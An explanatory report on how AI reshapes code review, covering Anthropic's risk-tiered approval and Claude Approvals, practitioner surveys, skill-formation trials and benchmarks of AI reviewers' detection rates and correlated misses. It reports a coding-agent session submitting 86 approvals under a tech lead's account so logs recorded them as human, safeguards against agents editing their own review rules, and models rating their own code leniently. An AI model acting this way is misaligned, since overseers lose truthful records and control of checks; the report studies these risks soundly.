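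Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, call this missing groundwork "reviewability debt". It consists of the reasons, testing and ownership that a reviewer has to supply if the author hasn't. They surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents didn't reject AI-written changes as such, but they wanted a limited scope, a rationale that fitted the project, testing beyond continuous integration, an author who answered questions, and someone who would own the code after the merge. Some of their answers were about hypothetical scenarios, and reviewers may be less strict with forty changes waiting than when filling in a questionnaire.

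Logs of actual reviews show what reviewers did, but they are hard to interpret. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Reviewers may have read the AI-generated code more closely, or it may have needed more fixing.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) measured reviews on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the usual level for human-written ones. This suggests that projects were careless with agents' work at first and then became more careful, whereas Yu and colleagues found that individual reviewers approved more of it and commented less as they got used to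 it.

Both findings could be right. Agarwal and colleagues track whether changes get a human review, while Yu and colleagues' comment counts reflect how thorough the reviews are. A project that starts requiring human review of every change may get many brief reviews. The periods the two studies cover also overlap only slightly.

Independent review is even harder to define. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, while 21.5% of human-written ones had similarly limited review. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work.

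Because the measurements couldn't settle such questions, Agarwal and colleagues turned to opinions. They sampled 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, had a language model label the claims in them, and used the labels to build a causal model with 26 factors and 67 links between them. Its main claim is that whether AI makes review better or worse depends on how much expertise the team has and how it organizes the work. They present the causal model as a set of hypotheses drawn from what practitioners believe, and warn that vocal early adopters and vendors write a lot of this material and that language models may have written some of it.

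### Learning less from the work

Reviewers learn about a part of the system by reading a colleague's changes to it. Most of the developers in the *Level Up!* survey said that review now feels less like mentoring, and half said it had become less useful for learning new ways to code. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether it still helps them understand the codebase. Some developers are reluctant to hand review over to agents. One interviewee didn't want an agent to do it all because review was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product."

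Anthropic studied the same concern among its own staff in August 2025 and published the results that December as *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. It surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 and examined how they used Claude Code. More than half said they could "fully delegate" 0–20% of their work to Claude. They mostly handed over tasks that were dull, low in stakes or easy to check. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* gives the figure as "up to 20%", which sounds more precise than it is. The questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, asked staff to predict their delegation a year ahead in bands of 20 percentage points, starting at 0–20%. If the question about current work used the same bands, the lowest would also cover anyone who could fully delegate nothing.

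Some of those interviewed feared losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude. Anthropic called this a "paradox of supervision", since using the model well takes coding skills that heavy use may weaken. This is a worry rather than a measured effect, but usage records do show people supervising Claude less often. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21 in the average session, while the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The study is more than a year old, and Claude has since come to write most of Anthropic's merged code, so the company's engineers would surely answer questions about delegation differently today.

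Anthropic's researchers also ran an experiment, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). They gave 52 mostly junior software engineers two tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant for the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without one. Engineers who had worked without AI averaged 67% on the quiz, while those who had worked with it averaged 50%. The gap was widest on debugging questions. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

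*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of such experiments, reports the result as "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score. That is 0.74 standard deviations, which is large for a learning study. Participants took the quiz straight after a short task, so it can't show whether the difference lasts. They were also learning a new tool, not reviewing a system they had known for years. The trial is most relevant to engineers who have to approve code in an unfamiliar area, and more of them will have to if companies move people from writing to reviewing.

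Scores seem to have depended a good deal on how participants used the assistant. Those who handed it the task, or relied on it to fix each error, tended to score below 40%. Those who asked it about concepts, or had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood, averaged 65% or more. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the higher scorers may simply have been more curious or more able.

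Other experiments are consistent with this pattern but don't prove it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to AI raised students' scores on a later test without it by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a smaller gain remained a week later. According to the survey *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, the gains were concentrated among students who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. The survey also describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants, in which AI help improved performance at the time but harmed later unaided work, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

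The comparison in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) is weaker. People who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86. People who were already worse at the puzzles may have been more likely to ask for help.

Reviewers can ask AI for an explanation or for an answer. In the *Level Up!* survey, 79% of those asked how they used AI for review said that it helped them understand a change or guided their reading of it, which is closer to asking for an explanation. But reviewers under pressure to approve faster have less time to question a model until the code makes sense.

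### Does anyone need to understand the whole codebase?

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, meaning a working picture of how all its parts fit together. *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, by the anonymous blogger claudenews (2026), quotes the rest of the claim, "we don't think anyone needs to", and summarizes the team's reasoning that engineers can ask the AI model to explain any part when they need it.

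Large software systems were too big for any one person to understand long before coding agents. One of the developers in the *Level Up!* interviews works in repositories that hold 22,000 to 25,000 projects, and nobody knows all of them. Companies have traditionally relied on somebody understanding each part, usually because that person wrote or reviewed it. The important question is whether anybody still does when an agent writes the code, other agents review it, and the one human involved skims the result.

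A few months earlier, an engineer at the software-testing company mabl had described a reason to worry in *The mental model you skip when an agent writes the code* (2026). A teammate's main fear about agents was shipping a change that nobody had ever built a mental model of, even if the code was good. The problems appear later, when something breaks and the nominal owner has no mental model to debug from, or when a reviewer goes along with a change they can't evaluate.

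The Claude Code team's answer is that the model can explain the code on demand, but this works only if the explanation is right. claudenews objects that if Claude both writes and explains the code, a team needs some way to tell when it is confidently wrong. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the software developer paddo (2026) reports 51 cases in which a model from another company reviewed a change after Claude had. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them. These numbers are rough, because one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29, Claude was running at medium effort, some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews, and paddo had Claude judge which of the other models' findings were real. Still, an engineer who relied on Claude's account of those changes could have missed the same bugs.

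Others think that people should stop reading code. In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) writes, "I don't read code anymore". Bronsdon sets the task and its limits, has agents gather evidence that the result works, and questions an oversight model about exceptions. On this view, reading the code yourself only slows the agents down. Bronsdon does exempt critical infrastructure and code where a failure could threaten lives. At an AI developer, that exemption arguably covers code that trains models or monitors what they do, but not code for a settings menu.

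The Claude Code team tests its approach by watching reverts and incidents, and Wang calls human reading "an imprecise proxy" for how risky a change is. Reverts and incidents don't show whether the engineers still understand the system, because agents can keep the code working for months while the team loses that understanding. The loss would more likely show up in how long people take to diagnose a failure that the model has explained wrongly. The team's published measures of human review (approvals, comments and waiting time) don't include this diagnosis time.

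## How have AI developers rebuilt code review?

In October 2026, the Claude Code team described a review process in which machines do most of the reading. Wang and colleagues Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt wrote that the team first made automated review thorough, then looked for the least human review time that wouldn't increase reverts or incidents. The process covers Claude Code's command-line tool and its desktop, web and mobile apps. Anthropic's main repository is separate and may follow other rules.

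### One change from start to finish

Suppose an engineer asks Claude to fix a bug in how the desktop app saves its settings. Claude writes the fix and runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that flags suspect or untidy code). The team asks it to show the output so that nobody has to rely on its claim that the tests passed. A second agent then reads the changes in a fresh context, without the conversation that produced them, so it doesn't start with the first agent's reasons for thinking the fix works.

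Once the pull request is open, CI checks the code's style and types, runs the tests on several platforms and builds the app. Meanwhile, a group of agents looks for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on whether each reported bug is real. The bugs they confirm go onto the pull request, ranked by severity. A separate review checks for security holes. A failed CI check or an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

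Risk-based approval comes next. The team's classifier sets the number of human approvers, from zero to two, based on how much harm the change could do. It therefore determines whether a change gets a human reviewer at all, while Tealium's automatic labels only show reviewers where to look first.

Changes to some files always need human review. paddo lists billing, the auto-updater and CI configuration. The team's other safeguards would probably help least here. Reverting a billing fault doesn't refund the customers it overcharged, a broken auto-updater could stop users from receiving the fix, and a bad change to the CI configuration could switch off the tests.

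An approved change joins a merge queue, which applies it to the latest version of the shared code and runs the checks again. Two changes that pass separately can fail together, for example if one renames a function that the other uses. The new code goes out behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use it first, then customers on the "latest" release channel, and finally those on the stable channel. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems. They can turn off the flag, release a fix or revert the change.

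The team doesn't expect any one of these layers to catch every fault. Together they catch more if they miss different faults. If three layers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 0.8% of faults get past all three, compared with 20% if they all miss the same ones. paddo's main objection is that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude, which makes shared misses more likely. A human approver is the layer most likely to miss different faults, but changes in the lowest tier don't have one.

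### Fifty rounds in one night

Automated review also needs a way to stop. According to paddo, one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. Each fix is new code, which can prompt new objections from a reviewer. paddo had a similar loop in a personal project, where some of the later bugs may have come from earlier fixes. InfoQ also mentions an automated reviewer on the Claude Code team that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

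The team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. A human colleague would have suggested that long before the fiftieth round. Such loops are also expensive. In March, Anthropic told customers that a review would generally average $15 to $25, so fifty average rounds would cost a customer $750 to $1,250.

### Who counts as the one human?

The team aims to involve at most one human in most pull requests, and that person can be the author. When people wrote the code, the author knew it best, but when Claude writes it, the author is the engineer who asked for it and may know it no better than a reviewer would.

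Engineers may need to do little themselves when they use Anthropic's new `/ship` command. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) explains that the command commits the engineer's pending changes, opens a pull request under the engineer's name, runs a review and fixes the findings that Claude judges valid. It then monitors the pull request for up to seven days and deals with failed checks, conflicts and comments. On the Claude Code team, an agent commonly does this follow-up work. A pull request can therefore change several times after the engineer last looked at it.

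The command won't commit files that set rules for agents, such as Claude's review instructions, or anything in GitHub's automation settings folder. The engineer has to commit those by hand. Like requiring a person for CI files, this precaution is meant to stop an agent from weakening the checks on its own work by editing the rules.

According to paddo, an agent's approval never counts as a person's on the Claude Code team. Such a rule works only if the records show which approvals came from agents, and at one company they didn't. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarizes a paper by Adam Manji, the technical lead at the financial technology startup Bashi AI. Manji audited a period when merges required a second person's approval. A coding-agent session had submitted all 86 approvals that his GitHub account gave to his engineers' pull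 requests. Of the 263 merges under that requirement, 71 (27%) had one of those approvals and no other.

GitHub logged all 71 merges as Manji's, and he had kept no record of which he had decided himself and which he had delegated. Anyone measuring review coverage from the logs would have counted them all as approved by a person. GitHub blocks its own Copilot agent from doing this, but it can't block another company's agent that uses a person's login.

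In its training material, Anthropic warns customers about a related gap. GitHub can count a bot's approving review toward the number required to merge. Anthropic advises companies to give every part of the code a human owner, require that owner's approval, cancel approvals when someone pushes new code, and keep the owners' credentials away from agents.

### From March to November

When Anthropic launched its Code Review product in March 2026, it was already running the AI reviewer on nearly all of its own pull requests. It wrote that the reviewer wouldn't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". By November, Anthropic was selling a tool that can approve them.

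| Date in 2026 | What the AI does | Who has to approve |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Comments on customers' and Anthropic's own changes | A person |
| October 15 | Blocks Claude Code merges while its findings are open | No person, one or two, depending on risk |
| November 23 | Approves routine changes where a customer's policy allows | Claude or a person, depending on the policy |

The October process is technically consistent with the March statement. The AI reviewer still doesn't replace a human approver, but the rule lowers the required number of human approvers to zero for some changes. For low-risk changes, the practical result is much the same as replacing the approver, because an automated decision exempts them from review by a colleague.

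Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes a product that combines Code Review with two new agents, both in beta. PR Steward fixes failing checks and responds to comments, and Anthropic designed it not to approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals reads a policy file in the team's repository and can approve routine changes by itself if the policy permits. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run it in observe-only mode, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026).

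Pogorelec also retells Anthropic's example from its own work. A product manager asked Claude whether anyone was already fixing a confusing page of documentation, and Claude opened a pull request with a correction. Code Review found no blocking problems, a documentation reviewer signed off, Claude Approvals passed it, and it merged that evening. The example Anthropic chose to publicize was a small documentation change, and a person still seems to have read it.

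Anthropic's advice to customers is not entirely consistent. If a company followed the training material in full and gave every file a human owner, Claude Approvals could not approve any change alone. Anthropic's own Claude Code team also treats findings differently from customers, because its open findings block a merge. According to Anthropic's documentation, Code Review's check never blocks a customer's merge by itself, and customers who want it to must set that up.

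The most obvious reason for the shift is volume. Anthropic wrote in November that most teams want a person to approve every change, which is easy to keep up when people write every line.

The team's growing trust in Claude's work is also part of the explanation, since a large volume of unreliable code would be a reason for more human review. In a July talk that Willison transcribed, a team member recalled frequently telling Claude no and asking whether it had checked particular files. The speaker said each new generation of models had let the team delegate more.

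Anthropic also built its AI reviewer to do more of the reviewing. Cat Wu, whose team worked on it, told O'Reilly that they plotted the number of bugs it found against the number of agents it used. They chose one of the most thorough settings because you need that if AI review is to be "a load-bearing part of your process." According to paddo, the Claude Code team also turns every past incident into a test for the reviewer, and drops any change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model that doesn't raise its score on those tests. But the tests come from incidents that somebody noticed, so a high score doesn't show how the reviewer would handle a new kind of fault.

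Competition may also have played a part. GitHub had let Copilot approve pull requests in September, and *Claude Ship* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes Anthropic as catching up.

### Did the number of reverts fall?

The team's main evidence for its process is that merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts may still have risen. For example, a team that merged 1,000 changes a month and reverted 5% of them would have 50 reverts. If merges then doubled and the share reverted fell by 40%, it would merge 2,000 changes a month and revert 3% of them, or 60.

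Both published figures are lower bounds ("more than"), so the true result could be higher or lower. The table shows how the number of reverts would have changed under different assumptions.

| Growth in merges | Share reverted falls 40% | Falls 45% | Falls 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | +20% | +10% | no change |
| 2.25-fold | +35% | +24% | +13% |
| 2.5-fold | +50% | +38% | +25% |

The number of reverts could have dropped only if the share had fallen by more than half, and the team would probably have reported such a fall. The most natural reading is a rise of between 10% and 50%.

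The share of changes that are reverted measures the quality of the average change, and by that measure the team improved. But users and on-call engineers are affected by the number of failures. The team says that cutting review time doesn't help if people spend the same time repairing what bad code breaks. Yet its guardrail metric is the rate of reverts and incidents, and if that rate holds steady, failures grow as fast as merges. A fifth more reverts for twice as many changes may still be worthwhile, particularly if agents do most of the repair work.

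The fall in the share is also hard to attribute to the review process. Anthropic released better models during those months, and better models write fewer bugs however their code is reviewed. If engineers or agents split their work into smaller pull requests, less could go wrong in each one. The team can also deal with a fault without a revert, by turning off a flag or shipping a correction. If it used those methods more often over the summer, the share would have fallen with no change in quality. And if the team counts reverts by the month the original change merged, September's changes had less time to fail than June's.

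Some faults never lead to a revert because nobody inside the company notices them. In March, *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) described a bug on Claude's main website that, on every visit, erased whatever a paying customer typed while the page was still loading. Anthropic fixed it three days after Orosz's complaint spread on social media, months before the team published its process. Less noticeable faults, such as a security hole that no attacker has found yet, can last much longer.

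None of this suggests the process is failing. Reverts would probably have risen much more if the team had kept merging at this rate with careless review. But the figures can't show whether changes that no colleague read are as safe as the rest. Revert and incident rates for each approval tier would help, although the classifier sends easier changes to the lower tiers, so those tiers should look safer anyway.

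### Is human reading a poor measure of safety?

Besides citing reverts, Wang and colleagues call human reading an imprecise proxy and would rather ask which check, automated or human, is best at catching a given fault. A compiler finds type errors more reliably than any person, and a feature flag limits the damage from a bad settings menu better than a second reviewer does. Because human attention is scarce, the team would rather use it to review billing code.

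Anthropic's own history partly supports this. Before it introduced its AI reviewer, only 16% of its pull requests received substantive review comments, and afterwards 54% did. The human review that the team gave up for low-risk changes may therefore not have been very thorough, although the 16% figure understates careful reading, since a reviewer can read closely and find nothing to say. Anthropic also describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly. The AI reviewer flagged it because it would have stopped people from logging in. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the problem on their own.

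The argument works best for faults that someone can describe in advance and assign to a check. A colleague may also notice that a change solves the wrong problem, or that the product would be better off without it. Neither problem will make a test fail or lead anyone to record an incident. Reverts, which the team uses to judge whether it has cut human reading too far, are also an imprecise proxy.

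The process also depends on being able to undo mistakes, which the team says it invested in heavily. That suits an app with feature flags and staged releases, but it would suit code that prepares training data much less well, since reverting the code can't undo the training. A developer that applied the Claude Code tiers to its training code would need to rate a change's risk partly by how hard its effects are to reverse.

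### Google, OpenAI and Amazon

The closest comparison at Google comes from one team in the Office of the CTO at Google Cloud. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) describes spending days with AI on a feature so large that no single reviewer could grasp it. Splitting it up made matters worse because the first piece couldn't merge without the second, the second needed the third, and the third had to be reviewed by someone in another time zone. By the end of the week, the main branch was broken.

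The team then had reviewers stop commenting on style in disposable agent-written code and concentrate on the design. Every pull request now comes with an AI-written guide to what changes, what might break and how risky the change is. Reviewers can also approve a change on condition that it passes its tests, which saves a 12-hour wait when the author is on the other side of the world.

Each of these methods has a drawback. A guide to the risky parts saves time if it is right, but in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, reviewers who started from an AI review looked mainly at the code it flagged. If the tests fail after a conditional approval and an agent rewrites the code until they pass, the merged version isn't quite the one the reviewer read. Anthropic's advice to cancel approvals after new commits would prevent that, but it would mean waiting for another approval.

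Boonstra reports that developers on the team started clicking "Approve" reflexively when faced with a constant stream of small approvals, such as a single improved line or an adjusted tool call. The team responded with quiet hours, so that requests don't arrive in the evening or at weekends. That may help with exhaustion, but it doesn't reduce the number of requests.

The account above covers only the Claude Code team. Google said in April that engineers across the company approve the AI-generated code. This appears stricter than the Claude Code team's rule because it has no tier that skips human approval. But the statement would still hold if engineers approved code that their own agents wrote, or clicked approve by reflex.

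OpenAI's approach is harder to classify. Its statement that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems concerns whole models and experiments, and does not specify how many people must read a given pull request. Daniel Selsam's remark about barely looking at raw code describes one researcher's habits, not a company rule. Selsam could work that way even under a strict approval rule if colleagues read the code.

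Amazon reportedly moved in the opposite direction from Anthropic. In March 2026, after a series of outages in its online store, the company told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on any AI-assisted change. Orosz quotes this from the *Financial Times*, which had seen a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president. The quoted line doesn't define "AI-assisted" or say how long the rule would last.

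The Claude Code team decides how many people must approve a change based on the change itself, while Amazon's rule depends on the author's seniority and whether they used AI. Amazon's approach makes sense if the main danger is an inexperienced engineer trusting an agent too much, which Orosz thinks may have caused some of the outages. It is also simpler to apply, because nobody has to build a classifier or trust its ratings. But it applies equally to a corrected spelling mistake and a change to the payment system, and it doesn't cover senior engineers' own AI-assisted changes.

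Requiring senior approval could also overload senior engineers. Where engineers use AI for nearly everything, "any AI-assisted change" covers nearly every change by a junior or mid-level engineer. These would all go to the smallest and busiest group of reviewers, whose delays would be the first to rise sharply as they neared capacity. If senior engineers hurry their reviews, their approval may be worth little more than that of a careful junior engineer.

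Advice on the website of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, is closer to Anthropic's approach. Engineers are responsible for whatever ships under their name, and at first they should read an agent's output line by line to learn where it fails. But "reading every line doesn't scale", so they should eventually build an AI reviewer, let it handle the first few passes and focus on the design and effects on other systems. An Amazon engineer could follow both this advice and Treadwell's rule by having the AI reviewer go first and a senior colleague approve the result. That colleague would then be looking for rare faults, which are easier to miss.

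## How far can AI reviewers stand in for people?

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that reads every pull request inside OpenAI. At Anthropic, an AI reviewer reads nearly every pull request, and some of the Claude Code team's low-risk changes get no human approver. Whether skipping human approval is safe depends on how many faults the AI reviewer misses, and how many of those a person would have caught.

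### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewer is a model that reads the changed lines and lists what looks wrong. It can't see how the change affects the rest of the code, so it misses some faults and raises false alarms. OpenAI's reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code.

Anthropic's Code Review uses some agents to search for bugs and others to check the findings, then ranks the remaining bugs by severity. It assigns more agents to larger changes, and the average review takes about 20 minutes.

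Searching and checking call for different standards. A searcher should report anything suspicious, because nobody will check a bug that it leaves out. A checker should be stricter, because every false alarm costs an engineer time. Trębacz and colleagues express the trade-off as the expected value of posting a comment:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

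Suppose checking a comment takes 15 minutes and a false alarm wastes another hour through distraction and lost trust. If the bug would take five hours to deal with later, the comment is worth posting when it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would take only half an hour, the chance has to be at least 83%.

OpenAI gave up some recall (the share of real faults found) for higher precision (the share of comments that are right), because engineers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. That trade-off makes sense when the tool assists a human reviewer. If nobody else will read the change, missed faults matter more and the tool should give more weight to recall.

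### Why comments are not caught faults

Anthropic's main figure for its AI reviewer is the rise in the share of pull requests with substantive review comments, from 16% to 54%. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* attributes the comments behind the 16% to human reviewers, though Anthropic doesn't specify who wrote them. If the 54% includes the AI reviewer's own comments, most of the rise may only reflect how often it finds something to comment on, and a reviewer could bring the figure to 100% by raising one trivial point on every change.

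Anthropic also reports that engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This is some evidence of precision, although busy engineers may ignore a bad comment instead of marking it. Comments can also be hard to judge. Trębacz, in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled dismissing comments that, after an hour of investigation, turned out to be right.

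In December 2025, OpenAI published a more useful measure, the share of its AI reviewer's comments that led authors to change their code. The share was 52.7% overall, 46% on pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and 53% on those written by people. The reviewer may be slightly worse at judging Codex's code, or authors may take less care over code they didn't write.

A code change made in response to a comment shows that somebody thought the comment was worth acting on, or at least easier to accept than to dispute. It doesn't show whether the reviewer missed other faults. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Code Assist on 174 pull requests, each with a known bug. AI judges rated 78% of the tool's comments as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the bugs.

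### How many faults do AI reviewers find?

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests on pull requests. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, traces 1,000 confirmed bugs in 98 open-source projects back to the pull requests that introduced them. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half were found later. The researchers gave each AI reviewer the code as it stood at the time, without saying it contained a bug. They counted a bug as found if it was among the reviewer's top five findings.

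| AI reviewer's model | Found, of bugs people caught in review | Found, of bugs discovered after the merge | Found overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |

The third column is the best evidence for AI review, since Opus 5 found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that had got past the original process. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. But Opus 5 missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught.

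Other benchmarks give much lower figures. In *SWE-PRBench* (March 2026), no model found more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. The best systems that Pereira and colleagues tested found about a third of the known bugs. Their strongest model, GPT-5.2, is older than most in the table, and they used simpler reviewing software, so these results probably understate what current reviewers can do.

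None of the tests in the table shows how many false alarms the reviewers raised. *SWR-Bench* (2025) found that some tools averaged more than seven per pull request. More recent results are better. In *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), agents searched 20 whole repositories for bugs. A panel of AI judges, which largely agreed with a human grader, considered about 85% of the findings valid, though the rate varied from 64% to 95% between models.

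The same agents found at most 20.8% of the bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They reported more faulty arithmetic and comparisons than maintainers fixed, and fewer failures to handle a type of input the code was supposed to support. Searching a whole repository is much harder than reviewing one change, so the low detection rate doesn't apply to pull requests, but the difference in the kinds of bugs might.

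AI reviewers will probably also do worse on an AI developer's own code than on open-source projects. When Yang and colleagues ran the test on two large private repositories at one company, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Reviewers could see only 23% of the bugs in those repositories from the changed lines alone, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. An AI developer can narrow the gap by giving its reviewer instructions and past incidents from its own code, as the Claude Code team does.

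### When two checks miss the same faults

Adding a second check helps most if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose one check misses a share m₁ of faults and another misses m₂. The share that both miss is

m₁·m₂ + r·√(m₁(1−m₁)·m₂(1−m₂))

where r is the correlation between their misses. It is zero if missing a fault in one check has no bearing on missing it in the other, and it rises as the checks miss more of the same faults. For a first check that misses 40% of faults and a second that misses 30%, the formula gives:

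| Correlation (r) | Faults both miss | Extra faults the second check catches, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 280 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 235 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 168 |
| 0.8 | 30% | 100 |

With these miss rates, r can't go much above 0.8. At that limit, the first check catches nothing that the second one misses, so the company could drop the first check and catch just as many faults.

In CRBugBench, people caught 50% of the bugs, Opus 5 caught 71.9%, and together they caught 82.1%. Both missed the remaining 17.9%. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 14%, so r, the correlation between their misses, is about 0.17. The 50% comes from how the researchers built the benchmark, though they found a similar split when they collected the bugs. The true correlation is probably higher, because the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has found yet.

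AI reviewers seem to find and miss the same bugs more often than they would by chance. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times on the same repositories. Other models found only 5% of the bugs that Luna never found, but 87% of those it found every time. If the models had picked bugs at random within each type of bug, both figures would have been between 12% and 17%.

Pooling reviews from different models may add little. In CRBugBench, GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the bugs in one review. Combining three of its own reviews raised this to 60.8%, while combining reviews from three different models gave 59.8%. Another company's model often caught serious bugs after Claude's review, according to paddo, but a second review by Claude might have caught some of them too.

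Experiments on writing code show the same tendency. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had agents from several companies write a missile-defense program from the same specification. They ran the 48 programs that passed an initial screen on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of these inputs, while independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Many programs had made the same geometry mistake. Campos (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, also found far more shared failures across twelve models and 224 problems than would be expected if failures were independent.

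People make shared mistakes too. Ron and colleagues repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 human programmers' failures were strongly correlated. Redundancy still helped in the repeat experiment, where having three programs vote on each answer cut average failures from 387 to 131.

Voting can also discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Code reviewers can do better by running the code to test a reported bug. But the Claude Code team has agents vote on whether each bug is real, so if most of them share a misconception, they could discard a real bug that one of them found.

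Better models may also make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Higher accuracy can still outweigh the extra overlap. If two checks each miss 30% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 19.5% of faults. If each check improves to missing 20% while the correlation rises to 0.7, both miss 15.2%.

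### Do models go easy on their own work?

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, and Anthropic uses Claude for both. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes the reviewer lenient by having models write code and then rate it, either in the same conversation or in a new one. In one test, a model rating code in a new conversation ranked a working patch above a broken one about 99% of the time. The rate fell to between 89% and 92% when the model rated its own code in the conversation where it had written it.

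Telling a model that it had written the code did little to bias its judgment. The bias came mainly from judging the work in the same conversation that produced it, so starting a new conversation largely removes the bias. The tests used models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Other apparent favoritism has simpler explanations. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over one by the Chinese model DeepSeek 75% of the time, while two other models judging the same pairs chose Haiku's about 64% of the time. The preference disappeared when the researchers removed differences in coding style. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and that some earlier studies didn't separate this from bias.

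A fresh context helps AI reviewers judge faults fairly more than it helps them find faults. For *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and its difference from the new-session score could be due to chance. Song claimed a broader advantage in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew the claim after repeating the experiment.

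A new session also doesn't protect a reviewer from misleading information in the pull request. In one CRBugBench task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the code was supposed to do. Agents now write many of these descriptions, so an agent that misunderstands the task can pass its mistake on to the reviewer.

The reviewer's ability may matter more than which company made it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), the reviewing model could rewrite the code. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, it fixed 26 failing ones and broke five working ones. GPT-5.5 did nearly as well reviewing its own programs, fixing 21 and breaking six, but when it reviewed Claude's, it fixed three and broke 13.

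### Replacing people

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired or bored, and it can give the thousandth change of the day the same effort as the first, which the research on rare faults and vigilance suggests people can't do. But in CRBugBench, bugs were harder for AI reviewers to find in larger changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of files. People have the same difficulty, and a company can reduce it for both by having its agents submit smaller changes.

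AI reviewers can also search far more of a codebase than a person has time to read. The reviewers in CRBugBench opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Their main weakness was working out what was wrong with the code they had read, and they seldom ran it to find out.

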